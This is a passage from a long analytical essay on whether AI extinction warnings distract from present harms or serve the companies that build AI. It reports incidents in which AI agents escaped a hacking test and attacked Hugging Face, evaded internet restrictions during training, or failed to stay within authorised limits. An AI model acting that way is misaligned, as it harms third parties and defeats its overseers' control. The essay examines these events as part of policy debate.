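These can come apart. A minister can rewrite the agenda of a summit while voters go on worrying about exactly what worried them before.

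### Public concern

The best test so far comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, by Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich. They ran three experiments with 10,800 people recruited through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. Study 1, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. Study 2, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Hoes and Gilardi balanced the samples for gender and political ideology, and nobody took part twice.

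Each study had four groups. One read five headlines, each with its opening lines, about AI as a threat to human existence. Another read five about AI's immediate risks to society, and a third read five about its benefits. The control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real news items in the style of the New York Times so that the texts would differ in content but not in tone.

Participants then rated statements about existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In Study 1, the researchers asked how likely AI was to cause each outcome or be capable of causing it, a measure they call "capability". They realised this question mixed up how probable a harm is with how bad it would be, so in Study 2 they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. In Study 3, they asked all three questions.

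The researchers preregistered 69 hypotheses across the studies, meaning that they filed their predictions in advance and couldn't choose afterwards which ones to count. With that many tests, some results will look impressive by luck. They therefore report P values adjusted for the number of tests. A P value is the probability of seeing an effect at least this large if the headlines really did nothing, and researchers usually look for one below 0.05. These are the effects of reading the extinction headlines:

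| Rating | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
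| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

People who read the headlines thought AI somewhat more capable of causing a catastrophe. If that worry reduced concern about immediate harms, the figures for immediate harm should be negative. Six of the seven are positive, though most are too small to tell apart from zero. The seventh is a drop of 0.42 points in Study 2, which narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance after adjustment. The larger Study 3 found no such drop, but it had no British participants, so it can't rule out that British readers react differently. Participants in Study 3 also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, and AI as more capable of causing immediate harms.

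This is good evidence of how people respond a few minutes after reading five headlines, but it can't show the effect of years of coverage. A more important limitation for this argument is that a rating scale doesn't make people choose between worries. Someone can rate both bias and extinction nine out of ten, but an editor has limited space on the front page. The first two studies also asked people to rank outcomes, which is closer to a forced choice, but the article gives no effect sizes for the rankings.

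Hoes was careful to say, in the University of Zurich's announcement, that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. Some safety advocates were less careful. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* cites the experiments and says the distraction claim "simply is not true". *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to treat AI systems as human, gives a better reading. It takes the result as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and institutions' agendas.

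Campaigns built on existential risk have not produced lasting mobilisation, according to Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), which is another reason to doubt that extinction has captured the public's attention. They tested messages for people trying to win support for AI regulation, and found that concern rose more readily when the message was about jobs, relationships or mental health.

### News coverage and searches

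Extinction also takes up a small part of the news. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) sorted articles from six regions by the kinds of AI risk they covered, and an article could cover several. Existential risks appeared in 6.7% of the North American articles and 9.0% of the European ones. Societal risks appeared in 50.9% and 52.2%, and legal and rights-related risks in about a third of the articles in each region. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) compared the press with academic papers on AI risk and found that journalists focus more than researchers on tangible social harms, such as misinformation and misuse.

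Neither study measured change over time, so neither can show whether extinction stories displaced other coverage. But they make it hard to believe that extinction has taken up most of the coverage of AI. Product news is more likely to have drawn attention away from present harms. In a 2018 study of the British press, five years before the statement on extinction, nearly 60% of articles about AI were about industry products, initiatives or announcements, according to the Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities.

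A late-2023 review by Erich Grunewald, on which Swoboda and colleagues rely heavily, offers some early evidence on change over time. Grunewald works on AI governance and says he is closer to the safety side. He used Google search data from January 2022 onwards to estimate whether interest in existential risk raised or lowered interest in other AI topics, after allowing for interest in AI generally. The effects were small and went both ways. When searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a series normally varies), searches about copyright fell by 0.3 standard deviations and searches about the Algorithmic Justice League, which Buolamwini founded, rose by 0.3. A rise of that size would take a topic from an average week to about the 62nd percentile. For most of the other topics and people, he couldn't distinguish the effect from zero.

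The calculation assumes that nothing else pushed several of these topics up or down together, and Grunewald admits that this is unrealistic. A single lawsuit or television interview could make it false. He also found that well-known critics gained followers on Twitter faster during the burst of extinction coverage in spring 2023, but ChatGPT had come out a few months earlier and everyone who talked about AI was getting more attention.

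### Is attention fixed?

The argument is most plausible if the total amount of attention is fixed, so that more attention to extinction means less for everything else. But AI gets far more attention than it used to, which makes the figures easy to misread.

Suppose a newspaper publishes 1,000 articles about AI in one year, including 500 on present harms and 50 on extinction. The next year it publishes 3,000, including 1,200 on present harms and 450 on extinction. The share of articles on present harms has fallen from 50% to 40%, but their number has more than doubled, so a critic can accurately cite the falling share and a safety advocate the rising number.

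Neither figure shows how many articles on present harms the paper would have published in the second year without the extinction stories. If it would have published 1,500, the extinction stories reduced coverage of present harms by 300 articles. If it would have published 1,000, they increased that coverage by 200, perhaps because alarm about extinction persuaded the editor to hire more AI reporters.

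Swoboda and colleagues break down the argument that talk of existential risk distracts from the harm AI does today into two premises. The first is that such talk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they push for self-regulation, leads companies to frame public debate around the future, and leads politicians to aim their bills at future AI. The second is that these effects distract from present harm. If both premises are true, the conclusion follows.

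Swoboda and colleagues then ask whether each effect exists, whether extinction talk caused it, and whether it would take anything away from present harms. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains that growth better than fear of extinction does, and could also explain the fear. Executives also dominated policy debates about tobacco and energy, even though they played down the risks. Swoboda and colleagues add that attention isn't always zero-sum, since worry about one AI risk can make people notice others. They conclude that the distraction claims are largely unsupported.

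The second author, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI training, though anyone can check the paper's reasoning. The analysis is better at showing that critics haven't proved their case than at showing they are wrong, because it often relies on a lack of evidence that extinction talk caused something. It also makes the critics' argument harder to defend than necessary, because they don't need all four effects; one real diversion, say of a legislature's time, would be enough. Swoboda and colleagues concede that there may be some trade-offs. Cleaning prejudice out of training data takes effort, and someone worried mainly about extinction may think that effort does nothing to reduce the danger they care about.

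### Money and researchers' time

Grunewald looked at grants from two American foundations that support AI ethics and found no sign that organisations working on present harms had more trouble raising money after spring 2023, as they should have if talk of extinction had drawn funds away. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, an increase from about $114,000 a year to $443,000. Its annual support for Gebru's institute, DAIR, rose from about $333,000 to $550,000. In November 2023 ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms, without saying over how many years.

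These figures cover only a handful of grants, and foundations can take many months to decide, so some grants may have been decided before the mood changed. The MacArthur Foundation made grants in 2023 to the Algorithmic Justice League ($500,000) and AI for the People ($350,000), but Grunewald's table shows no new MacArthur grant to DAIR, which the foundation had given $1 million in 2021. His evidence makes a sudden collapse in funding unlikely but doesn't rule out a gradual decline.

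The sums given to AI safety are much larger. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025) reports that Open Philanthropy, the main effective altruist funder, has directed $336 million to AI safety research on alignment (making systems pursue the goals their developers intend). Work on present harms did not necessarily lose that money, because donors who gave out of fear of extinction might otherwise have paid for malaria nets. *Beyond the robot apocalypse*, a short essay by the bioethicists Jecker, Atuire and colleagues, says that talk of catastrophe steers investors towards philosophers who work on future threats, but it doesn't show where the money would have gone instead.

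The cake comparison fits researchers' time best, since a doctoral student who spends five years on deceptive behaviour in language models can't spend the same five years on hiring software. A good study would be to follow the careers of people entering both fields and ask them what they would otherwise have done. Without one, people can only guess whether AI safety recruits future AI ethics researchers or mostly people who would have gone into physics or finance.

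### Law-making

The AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 is the example that best supports the critics. Three of its four roundtables on risk covered topics related to existential risk, and one dealt with democracy, human rights and fairness. Before the summit opened, Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, warned that humanity could lose control of AI completely. The AI Now Institute's *The AI debate is happening in a cocoon* objected that such discussions were far removed from how people use AI, and that AI was already doing economic and physical harm, mostly to vulnerable people.

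The organisers of the Bletchley summit said that existing international processes and national governments were better placed to deal with bias and misinformation. Swoboda and colleagues find this reasonable, and compare the meeting to climate summits, which discuss global warming more than local air pollution. But a summit has a fixed number of sessions, and its host chooses the topics. If the British government had been less worried about extinction, it would probably have chosen different topics or held no summit at all. If it would have held no summit, then the focus on extinction at Bletchley took no attention away from present harms.

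Not all British politicians shared Sunak's priorities. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a House of Lords committee said fears for human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, though it didn't rule out catastrophe.

The American record doesn't fit the argument well. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued days before the summit, covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as dangerous capabilities, and Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive". President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but it still shows what the White House paid attention to in 2023. In 2024 Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. One of his reasons was that the bill overlooked smaller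 systems that might do as much damage. If talk of extinction were crowding out attention to present harms, he should have done the opposite. In autumn 2025 he signed one law on catastrophic risk from the most advanced models and another on companion chatbots.

Still, a list of laws that passed leaves out any that legislators neglected to write. Loi and colleagues note that an Open Philanthropy fellowship placed a staff member with Martin Heinrich, who later became one of the four senators leading the Senate's AI forums, including the forum where Schumer asked his guests for their probability of doom. The placement shows access, but someone would have to find a hearing that Heinrich's group cancelled or a discrimination bill it shelved to show distraction. Committee staff would know, but nobody seems to have asked them.

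### Whittaker's moral argument

One form of the critics' complaint is about whose suffering counts, so it would still apply even if attention to present harms had doubled. Meredith Whittaker made it in an interview with Slate, which Belshaw quotes at length in *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*. She says AI systems already threaten low-wage workers, Black people, women and disabled people, among others. If a danger is big enough to worry about only once it also reaches the most privileged person in the world, she argues, then threats to everyone else "don't matter until they matter for that most privileged person".

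The immediate provocation was Hinton's comment to CNN, after he left Google in May 2023, that Gebru's concerns were not as "existentially serious" as his own. In Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’*, Whittaker called this stunning. She took him to mean that the harms weren't existential to *him*, a rich man with investments in AI companies. She added that he had shown no solidarity when Gebru, Mitchell and others took risks to stop harm that was already happening.

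Hinton uses "existential" for threats to humanity, while Whittaker uses it for threats to anyone's existence, even one person's. Her usage doesn't refute his claim, since a danger to eight billion people is larger than a danger to one. Extinction would kill the poor as well as the rich, and most safety advocates want governments to act before the danger reaches anyone, so it is also unfair to say that they want to wait.

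Whittaker's argument is much stronger as a description of who gets a hearing. No prime minister called a summit after Gebru published her measurements of biased face analysis in 2018 or lost her job over a paper on language models in 2020, but one did within six months of Hinton's resignation. Hinton's fame and the scale of the alleged danger help explain the difference. Very plausibly, so does the fact that decision-makers could imagine themselves among the victims. Whittaker's remedy was to build power outside that group. She told Context that meaningful regulation would come from demands by the people most at risk of harm, and she put her hopes in privacy laws and labour organising.

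*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* extends the complaint to the difference between rich and poor countries. It accuses wealthy countries of "minimizing future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering". But it says the usual list of immediate harms also fails to capture the prospects of people in the global South.

### AlgorithmWatch's objection

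Some critics accept that there are long-term risks but object to how safety advocates weigh them. In a September 2025 paper by Loi and colleagues, AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that investigates the effects of automated decisions, says it takes both short-term and long-term risks seriously. It rejects AGI as the focus because, it argues, treating AGI's arrival as destiny turns the question "what kinds of AI do we want?" into "how do we control the superintelligence that is coming?"

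Loi and colleagues agree that work on near-term accountability and work on long-term safety could in theory help each other. But they think this stops being true once people rank dangers by expected value (the size of an outcome multiplied by its probability), because the vast number of future lives that longtermists count then outweighs any present injustice. The calculation also fails to protect rights, since it allows any wrong if the benefit elsewhere is large enough. They conclude that genuine dialogue is impossible while such methods dominate, because one framework is "designed to override the other".

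This is a serious objection to longtermism, but it doesn't apply to many safety advocates. Even without counting future generations, a 1% chance of killing the eight billion people alive today amounts to 80 million expected deaths. That is enough to justify a good deal of work without outweighing every other concern. The claim about dialogue is also too strong, since some people, including Bengio, work on both kinds of risk.

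The paper's doubts about the probabilities also apply to polls that ask experts how likely human-level AI is by some date. The answers are opinions about something without precedent, and calculations based on them can look more exact than they are. Safety advocates can reply that refusing to estimate a probability doesn't make it zero. Governments also have to decide how much to spend on preventing nuclear war without past nuclear wars to count.

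Loi and colleagues also suggest how present harms could themselves lead to catastrophe. Violations of human rights weaken democracy, weak democracies fail to cooperate, and a world that can't cooperate can't deal with threats to its survival. They say this chain is about as plausible as AI escaping human control, but that longtermists neglect it because it is harder to model. They offer no evidence for that comparison and acknowledge that the idea needs research. If they are right, even someone who cared only about extinction would have a reason to work on present harms such as wrongful arrests.

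### Would work on one danger help with the other?

Safety advocates say that the harms critics describe come from today's systems, and that more capable ones would make many of them worse. For example, a government that now needs thousands of officials to read its citizens' messages could use software to do it around the clock. In *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, Bengio, Hinton and others warned that cybercrime and social manipulation could escalate rapidly if people lost control of AI. In *Machines of ruthless efficiency*, Carlini writes that "doom" mostly just takes what other people already worry about one step further, and would like the two camps to stop fighting and persuade everyone else that things might go badly. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a reply to the Nature editorial, asks why people shouldn't care about both kinds of risk and the connections between them.

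*AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) goes further, asserting that revealing one danger "definitively" increases awareness of similar ones. The Zurich experiments don't support a claim that strong. In Study 1, people who read about extinction also thought AI slightly more capable of causing immediate harm, but in Study 3 this effect was no longer significant after adjustment.

Extinction talk has served the critics' purposes in at least one recent case. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* uses the companies' own warnings to question why anyone lets private firms hold so much power, whether or not extinction follows. Current Affairs is a left-wing magazine and not a natural ally of Silicon Valley.

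Critics answer that present harms, taken a step further, often lead somewhere other than extinction. A wrongful arrest happens because police trust a bad match, and a more accurate program would make that mistake less often. It would also let the police track more people, which worries critics just as much but has nothing to do with a machine escaping control. And someone can accept that AI is becoming more dangerous without accepting the extinction story. The computer scientist Cal Newport takes the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents as typical of what to fear from the labs' present course. In *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, he expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk", and he thinks this harm is entirely avoidable. Safety advocates see the same attack as an early, mild case of what they have been warning about.

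The disagreement matters more for some laws than for others. Someone who fears extinction and someone who fears discrimination can both support independent testing, access for outside auditors and a duty to report accidents. They would find it harder to agree on a rule that only a few licensed companies may train the most powerful models. Such a rule would make it easier for a government to watch for catastrophe, but it would also give those companies more of the power that Whittaker wants to take away from them.

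## Do extinction warnings serve the companies that build AI?

Some of the chief executives who warn that AI could cause human extinction run companies that would gain from strict AI licensing. Many critics think this is no coincidence. They say the warnings advertise the product, win the companies a say in writing the rules, and shift the blame for accidents from the makers to the machines. Each charge has some truth in it, though the evidence that companies profit from the warnings is mixed. Even if they do profit, that would not show that the warnings are false.

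### Fear as advertising

Richard Seymour argues in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that extinction warnings help AI companies sell their products. A car maker would gain nothing by announcing that its cars might explode, he reasons, but AI companies sell power, and a system capable of overthrowing humanity could presumably also do a company's accounts. When insiders say their products could wipe out humanity, he writes, they mean that their own work is supremely important and needs unprecedented investment.

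Michael Burry, the investor famous for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crash, made a similar argument in September 2026. Amodei had just called on the industry to pace its most advanced work, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had agreed. Burry called this "self-serving", according to the Tom's Guide article *The guy who predicted the housing crisis is calling B.S*. He argued that talk of danger makes OpenAI and Anthropic look more valuable to future shareholders, and that a general slowdown would make it harder for Chinese and open-source developers to catch them.

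Gebru thinks the companies also have armed forces in mind when they issue these warnings. She told Duran in *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)* (2026), a podcast published on 5 November, that they had been "amping up this rhetoric" because they wanted defence contracts and because OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public. There is plenty of defence money to compete for. The Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* (2026) reported that a market researcher at an investors' event in San Francisco that October said the US government was allocating $13.5 billion to autonomous systems and AI. In a later interview with CNN, Gebru objected to treating AI mainly as a matter of national security. She worried that decisions about AI could then disappear from public debate, according to Fakti.bg's *AI Should Not Be Reduced to a National Security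 Issue*.

Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology at Virginia Tech, described a related mistake in a 2021 essay, before ChatGPT existed. He coined the term "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a company's inflated claims but treats them as horrifying instead of delightful. Suppose a start-up boasts that its app can predict whatever a teenager will buy. A critic who warns that the app threatens free will is also telling readers that it works. Vinsel was complaining about critics of technology, who can produce criti-hype with the best intentions. Writers on present harms do it too if they assume that a face-matching system can find anyone anywhere because the seller says so.

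A claim is hype only if it is inflated. Gebru said in September that OpenAI was using mathematical results to impress the public, investors and the press with a superintelligence that doesn't exist, according to MDZ's *Por qué el discurso apocalíptico de la IA*. But a computer can check many of the proofs OpenAI published in October, and a correct proof isn't hype, though it may impress investors as much as an inflated claim would.

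### A say in the rules

Politicians who fear a technology they don't understand tend to ask its makers what to do about it. Gebru calls the result regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it. She made her fullest recent statement of this argument on 1 October 2026, in Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight*, two days after leading technology executives signed a safety agreement at the White House. She said Elon Musk, Altman and Amodei were "marketing their systems as all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent" when they should have been discussing faulty and unreliable systems. She said they were also lobbying to police themselves so that nobody would hold them liable under existing laws.

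Philip Ball, writing in Prospect, blames the press as well. He argues that reporters assumed the people who make the technology must know best, and so the industry set the terms of the debate. He quotes Bender's complaint about "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle", in which the press believes insiders and classes critics as sceptics. Paris Marx, a Canadian technology critic, makes a milder case in an essay for the news site Zeteo, which had published the opposite view from Nate Soares a day earlier. Marx asks readers to treat the industry's warnings with caution instead of assuming that insiders are the most trustworthy guides to where the technology is heading.

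The first of the US Senate's AI forums, in September 2023, shows how executives can dominate a policy discussion. MIT Technology Review's *An inside look at Congress's first AI regulation forum* (2023) describes a guest list that leaned heavily towards them. Deborah Raji, an AI accountability researcher who attended, said some senators repeated to reporters what the executives had told them. But her example was Schumer passing on Bill Gates's view that AI would solve hunger, which is a promise rather than a warning. Raji thought the organisers had invited famous names to attract senators, more than 60 of whom came, so most of the executives would probably have been invited even if nobody had ever mentioned extinction.

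### Who was to blame for the Hugging Face attack?

In July 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI got out of an internal test of their hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI says it did not work out until 20 July, about a week after the attack, that its agents were probably responsible.

Many people said that the models had gone rogue. In *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State (w/ Jill Lepore)*, the journalist Chris Hedges describes more than 1,000 AI systems colluding in secret and a swarm that developed its own goals. He regards the owners of AI companies as a greater danger than the technology.

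Others said that OpenAI had run an unsafe test. The Contrarian, an American political newsletter, calls superintelligence the ultimate "accountability sink", the writer Dan Davies's term for an arrangement that lets people pass blame along until nobody is held responsible. Airline passengers meet one when the clerk at the desk can't change a decision and nobody knows who can. The Contrarian argues that OpenAI should have admitted that it had made a weapon and committed a crime with it, but that the company talked as though it had discovered a mysterious creature. TechCentral.ie's *AI doom threats obscure the reality of our hacky computer systems* also blames bad security. Gebru had made the general point earlier, in a remark quoted in She Writes AI's *Warnings Ignored*: once people describe a system as having its own agency, "we are asking the machine to be ethical".

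Both accounts can be true, because one explains why the agents did something nobody had asked for and the other is about who should have stopped them. If a tiger walks out through a gate that the zoo left open, the tiger chose where to go, but the zoo is still at fault. Courts in many places hold the keeper of a wild animal liable for the harm it does even if the keeper was careful, because wild animals are known to be unpredictable. Calling a machine unpredictable can therefore strengthen the case for holding its maker responsible.

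Extinction warnings might even hurt a company in court. Negligence usually depends on whether the defendant could have foreseen the harm. Altman signed the 2023 statement on extinction, so his company would find it awkward to claim that it could not have foreseen an AI system escaping control.

Talk of rogue agents has not kept the authorities away either. Senator Richard Blumenthal wrote to Altman demanding answers about the attack, according to Science and Culture Today's *Who Benefits from Apocalyptic Claims About AI?* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection and competition law, is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies over how they contain their agents and disclose incidents. It plans to make executives from OpenAI and Anthropic testify, according to AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*.

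A lawsuit by Hugging Face might have revealed more, because OpenAI would have had to hand over documents about its training and safety practices. Nvidia, which sells OpenAI its chips, agreed to buy Hugging Face in September for about $12.9 billion. The National Memo's *No Brakes! Anthropic Speeding Toward IPO As The World Awaits AI Disaster* suggests that preventing such a lawsuit was part of Nvidia's motive. Its only evidence is the timing and Nvidia's business interests, and it acknowledges that Nvidia and Hugging Face had long-standing ties.

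Events since the attack give some reason to doubt that ordinary security work will be enough. Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and Meta have all disclosed incidents since July. In September, after OpenAI had strengthened its controls, another of its agents got past restrictions on internet access during training. Probably the whole industry is careless and the systems are also hard to contain, but neither excuses the companies.

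### Insincere, profitable or false?

Arguments about motive often merge three claims that could each be true without the others: that the people giving the warnings don't believe them, that the warnings help companies, and that the warnings are false.

The claim that the warnings are insincere has the least support, and several critics don't make it. Ball says the industry has sold the myth of its own genius so successfully that it now seems to believe the myth. The Contrarian accepts that there are plenty of true believers. Gebru hears a coded message in the warnings that AI will bring utopia if the good guys control it and an apocalypse if anyone else does. A vain person could sincerely believe that. Gebru also told Duran that when she asked Musk in 2015 why he worried about AI more than climate change, he replied that climate change wouldn't kill every single human, but AI could.

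The warnings are also older than the products. In *For 10 years I've listened to people say AI will kill us*, Mark O'Connell (2026) recalls that just over a decade ago, when AI was still mostly an abstract idea to the public, he spent months with Bostrom and others who feared superintelligence. O'Connell didn't believe them then, but they had no AI products to sell. In Persuasion's *Sebastian Mallaby on AI Safety and the Race for Superintelligence*, Mallaby, who wrote a book about Google DeepMind, says its two scientific founders met at a lecture on safety. He adds that when Musk and Altman first discussed founding OpenAI in 2015, they talked about being safer than DeepMind, and that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they thought it wasn't safe enough. This history makes it very unlikely that somebody invented the fear to market today's models, though companies could still use it in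 their marketing now.

Even if extinction warnings help the companies that build AI, the warnings could still be true. A shopkeeper may sell more fireworks by putting up a sign that says they can take your hand off, even when the sign is accurate.

A speaker's financial interest is a good reason not to rely on their word. If Amodei would warn of extinction whether or not the danger existed, his warning is no evidence of danger. Anyone who believed in the danger only because he said so would then have reason to return to their earlier view, which needn't be that AI is safe. Bostrom's argument and Hinton's opinion don't depend on Amodei's honesty. The same caution should apply to people who profit from reassurance, such as the investors and founders who told each other in San Francisco that light regulation would mean higher profits.

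Critics can also rely too much on suspicion of the industry's motives. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* describes left-leaning critics who reflexively reply that the industry is just trying to scare people. The writer shares much of their distrust but thinks this reply comes too easily to people who already doubt everything the industry says.

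### Have the warnings made money?

OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion in September 2026 at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March, Reuters reported in *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation* (2026). Months of alarming news about its agents clearly hadn't stopped the valuation from rising by nearly two-thirds. But OpenAI's annualised revenue had also roughly doubled since 2025, to over $40 billion by August, according to The Business Times. That growth gave investors an ordinary reason to pay more, so we can't tell from the valuation whether the warnings added anything.

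Some of what the companies did was expensive. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August 2026 and suspended more in September. According to Reuters, it then shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a new model that hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. Burry's theory can explain why a company would want everybody to slow down together, but it is worse at explaining why one would stop alone, since its rivals could use the time to catch up.

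However, holding back a model can be good publicity. In NDTV's *Extinction Not A Credible Risk*, Sara Hooker, an AI researcher who used to work at Google, brings up GPT-2. OpenAI at first withheld the full version in 2019 as too dangerous, but the model now seems quaint. Hooker also asks why Altman and Amodei don't act on their fears in their daily work, since they control the technology. The pauses are a partial answer, though both companies went on building.

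The military market only partly fits the theory that extinction warnings are advertising. Anthropic warns about catastrophe more than most of its competitors, but when Amodei resisted the use of its models for mass surveillance and for drones without human control, Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, made a deal with OpenAI instead. Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, presents this as a case of hype making the government covet the technology, and he may be right, but Anthropic still lost the business.

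Warnings are even harder to explain as a sales pitch when they come from people who have resigned. On Twin Cities PBS, the reporter Amrith Ramkumar pointed out that Jacob Coxon had left Anthropic and so didn't obviously stand to gain from the regulation he wanted. That is a reason to think Coxon is sincere, though Anthropic might still profit from his warnings.

### The White House accord and the state laws

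The agreement Gebru was criticising on Democracy Now! is a 308-word document that Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's xAI. It says each company should have internal controls, a team to check that they work, an outside auditor and a board committee to read the reports. Companies were already doing some of this, according to NEPM's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", and it contains no penalties or deadlines. Senator Elizabeth Warren called self-regulation "a recipe for disaster".

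This is close to the self-supervision that Gebru says the companies want. It is further from a version of the capture argument popular in Trump's circle. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, says companies such as Anthropic make gloomy claims to hype their models and raise money, and he calls this regulatory capture. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, has accused the leading companies of wanting rules so costly to obey that competitors can't keep up. A voluntary accord can't hold competitors back this way because it imposes no costs on them.

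AI Central argues that it still could. The accord says it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" later. If Congress did so, the companies that signed would already have the necessary staff and auditors, while smaller developers would still have to pay for them. That would be regulatory capture in the ordinary sense, but Congress hasn't codified the steps so far.

The accord's weakness is also hard to blame on extinction warnings. Earlier in September, Amodei had asked for outside evaluators inside the leading companies and OpenAI had called for mandatory national rules, but the accord gave them less than that. Trump had already repealed Biden's executive order and signed another meant to block state regulation of AI, so his dislike of regulation is the simpler explanation. Without the warnings, he might not have held the meeting. Some safety advocates were as unhappy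 with the result as Gebru was. David Robinson, who had recently resigned as a leader on OpenAI's safety team, told the Los Angeles Times that the accord was "no substitute for hard law".

The record in the states is mixed too. Anthropic supported the California law on catastrophic risk that Newsom signed in 2025, and OpenAI dropped its opposition to California safety bills in September 2026. Large companies do sometimes back rules they can easily meet. But Greg Brockman, who signed the accord for OpenAI, also helps fund Leading the Future, a political fund that has attacked the New York politician Alex Bores to prevent AI regulation. His spending would make little sense if laws like these favored the biggest companies. Anthropic pays for a separate fund that is friendlier to regulation, according to a summary of StationLM's *The Ezra Klein Show*. That position could still serve Anthropic's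 interests, so the capture argument is more convincing about particular companies and bills than about the industry as a whole.

### What would count against the argument?

Altman said OpenAI wouldn't hold its IPO, or first sale of shares to the public, in 2026 because the focus on safety made it an "ill-advised moment". Gebru had linked the extinction talk to the coming IPOs. When OpenAI postponed its own, she told Duran that the companies were now using the same talk as "an excuse not to IPO". Burry also thinks the delay strengthens the impression that the technology is so powerful it needs extraordinary precautions.

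Either reading could be correct, but if both the sale and its postponement fit the theory, neither is evidence for it. The opposite case, that danger is bad for business, is also easy to make. The National Memo argues that Anthropic is hurrying to sell shares because a real AI disaster would destroy investors' hopes.

A better version of the argument would make testable predictions. If fear attracts investors, companies that warn loudly should raise money on better terms than quieter companies with similar revenue and growth. Their executives should also warn more often before a funding round than after it. Anyone could compile the dates of warnings from public statements, but they would have to account for big AI news, which produces both warnings and investment.

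A company's prospectus could also provide evidence, because securities law makes the company liable if it misleads investors. If a company talked about extinction in public but left it out of the prospectus, critics would have some of their best evidence. Including it would prove less, because lawyers tend to list every imaginable risk. The FTC's investigation might produce internal messages, which would be more revealing. The charge of insincerity would become much stronger if executives had discussed which warnings would excite investors. Evidence that they worried about frightening customers away would seriously weaken the theory that the warnings are advertising.

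### Marcus's charge of an own goal

In his 2026 essay, Gary Marcus argues that people who warned that AGI was close wanted to slow AI down but accidentally sped it up. By saying that language models would soon change everything, he says, they gave the companies "essentially free publicity" and persuaded the White House that the models were vital to the nation. Because many of them were independent of the companies, officials took them more seriously. Marcus fears that governments will now use unreliable systems in war, and that nobody will listen when a more dangerous kind of AI arrives.

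His essay doesn't separate the effect of the warnings from the effect of the products. Hundreds of millions of people tried ChatGPT for themselves, and many officials would have taken an interest in AI even if Yudkowsky had never written about it. The charge also depends partly on the claim that the warnings oversold the technology, which is harder to argue now that the models do so well at mathematics.

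The companies' history gives him better evidence than their publicity does. If Mallaby is right, fear of unsafe AI helped create DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and each new company added to the race its founders said they feared. Jaan Tallinn, one of the billionaires Gebru named to Duran, helped create Skype and has spent years warning about existential risk. He also invested in DeepMind and Anthropic. Somebody would probably have built large language models anyway, but it might have taken longer.

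Marcus still wants much more work on AI safety, and says that even ten or twenty years wouldn't be a lot of time to prepare. He thought Coxon exaggerated what AI was likely to do soon, but called Coxon's account of how people think inside OpenAI and Anthropic "disconcerting (and plausible)".

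## Is the pursuit of AGI tied to eugenics, as some critics argue?

Gebru and Torres trace the wish to build AGI back to eugenics, the project of breeding supposedly better human beings. They document several historical links but have much less evidence that eugenic ideas drive AI companies today. Even a complete record of those links wouldn't show whether AI is dangerous. They also make an argument about safety testing that doesn't depend on this history and has held up better than the rest of their paper.

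### The seven ideologies

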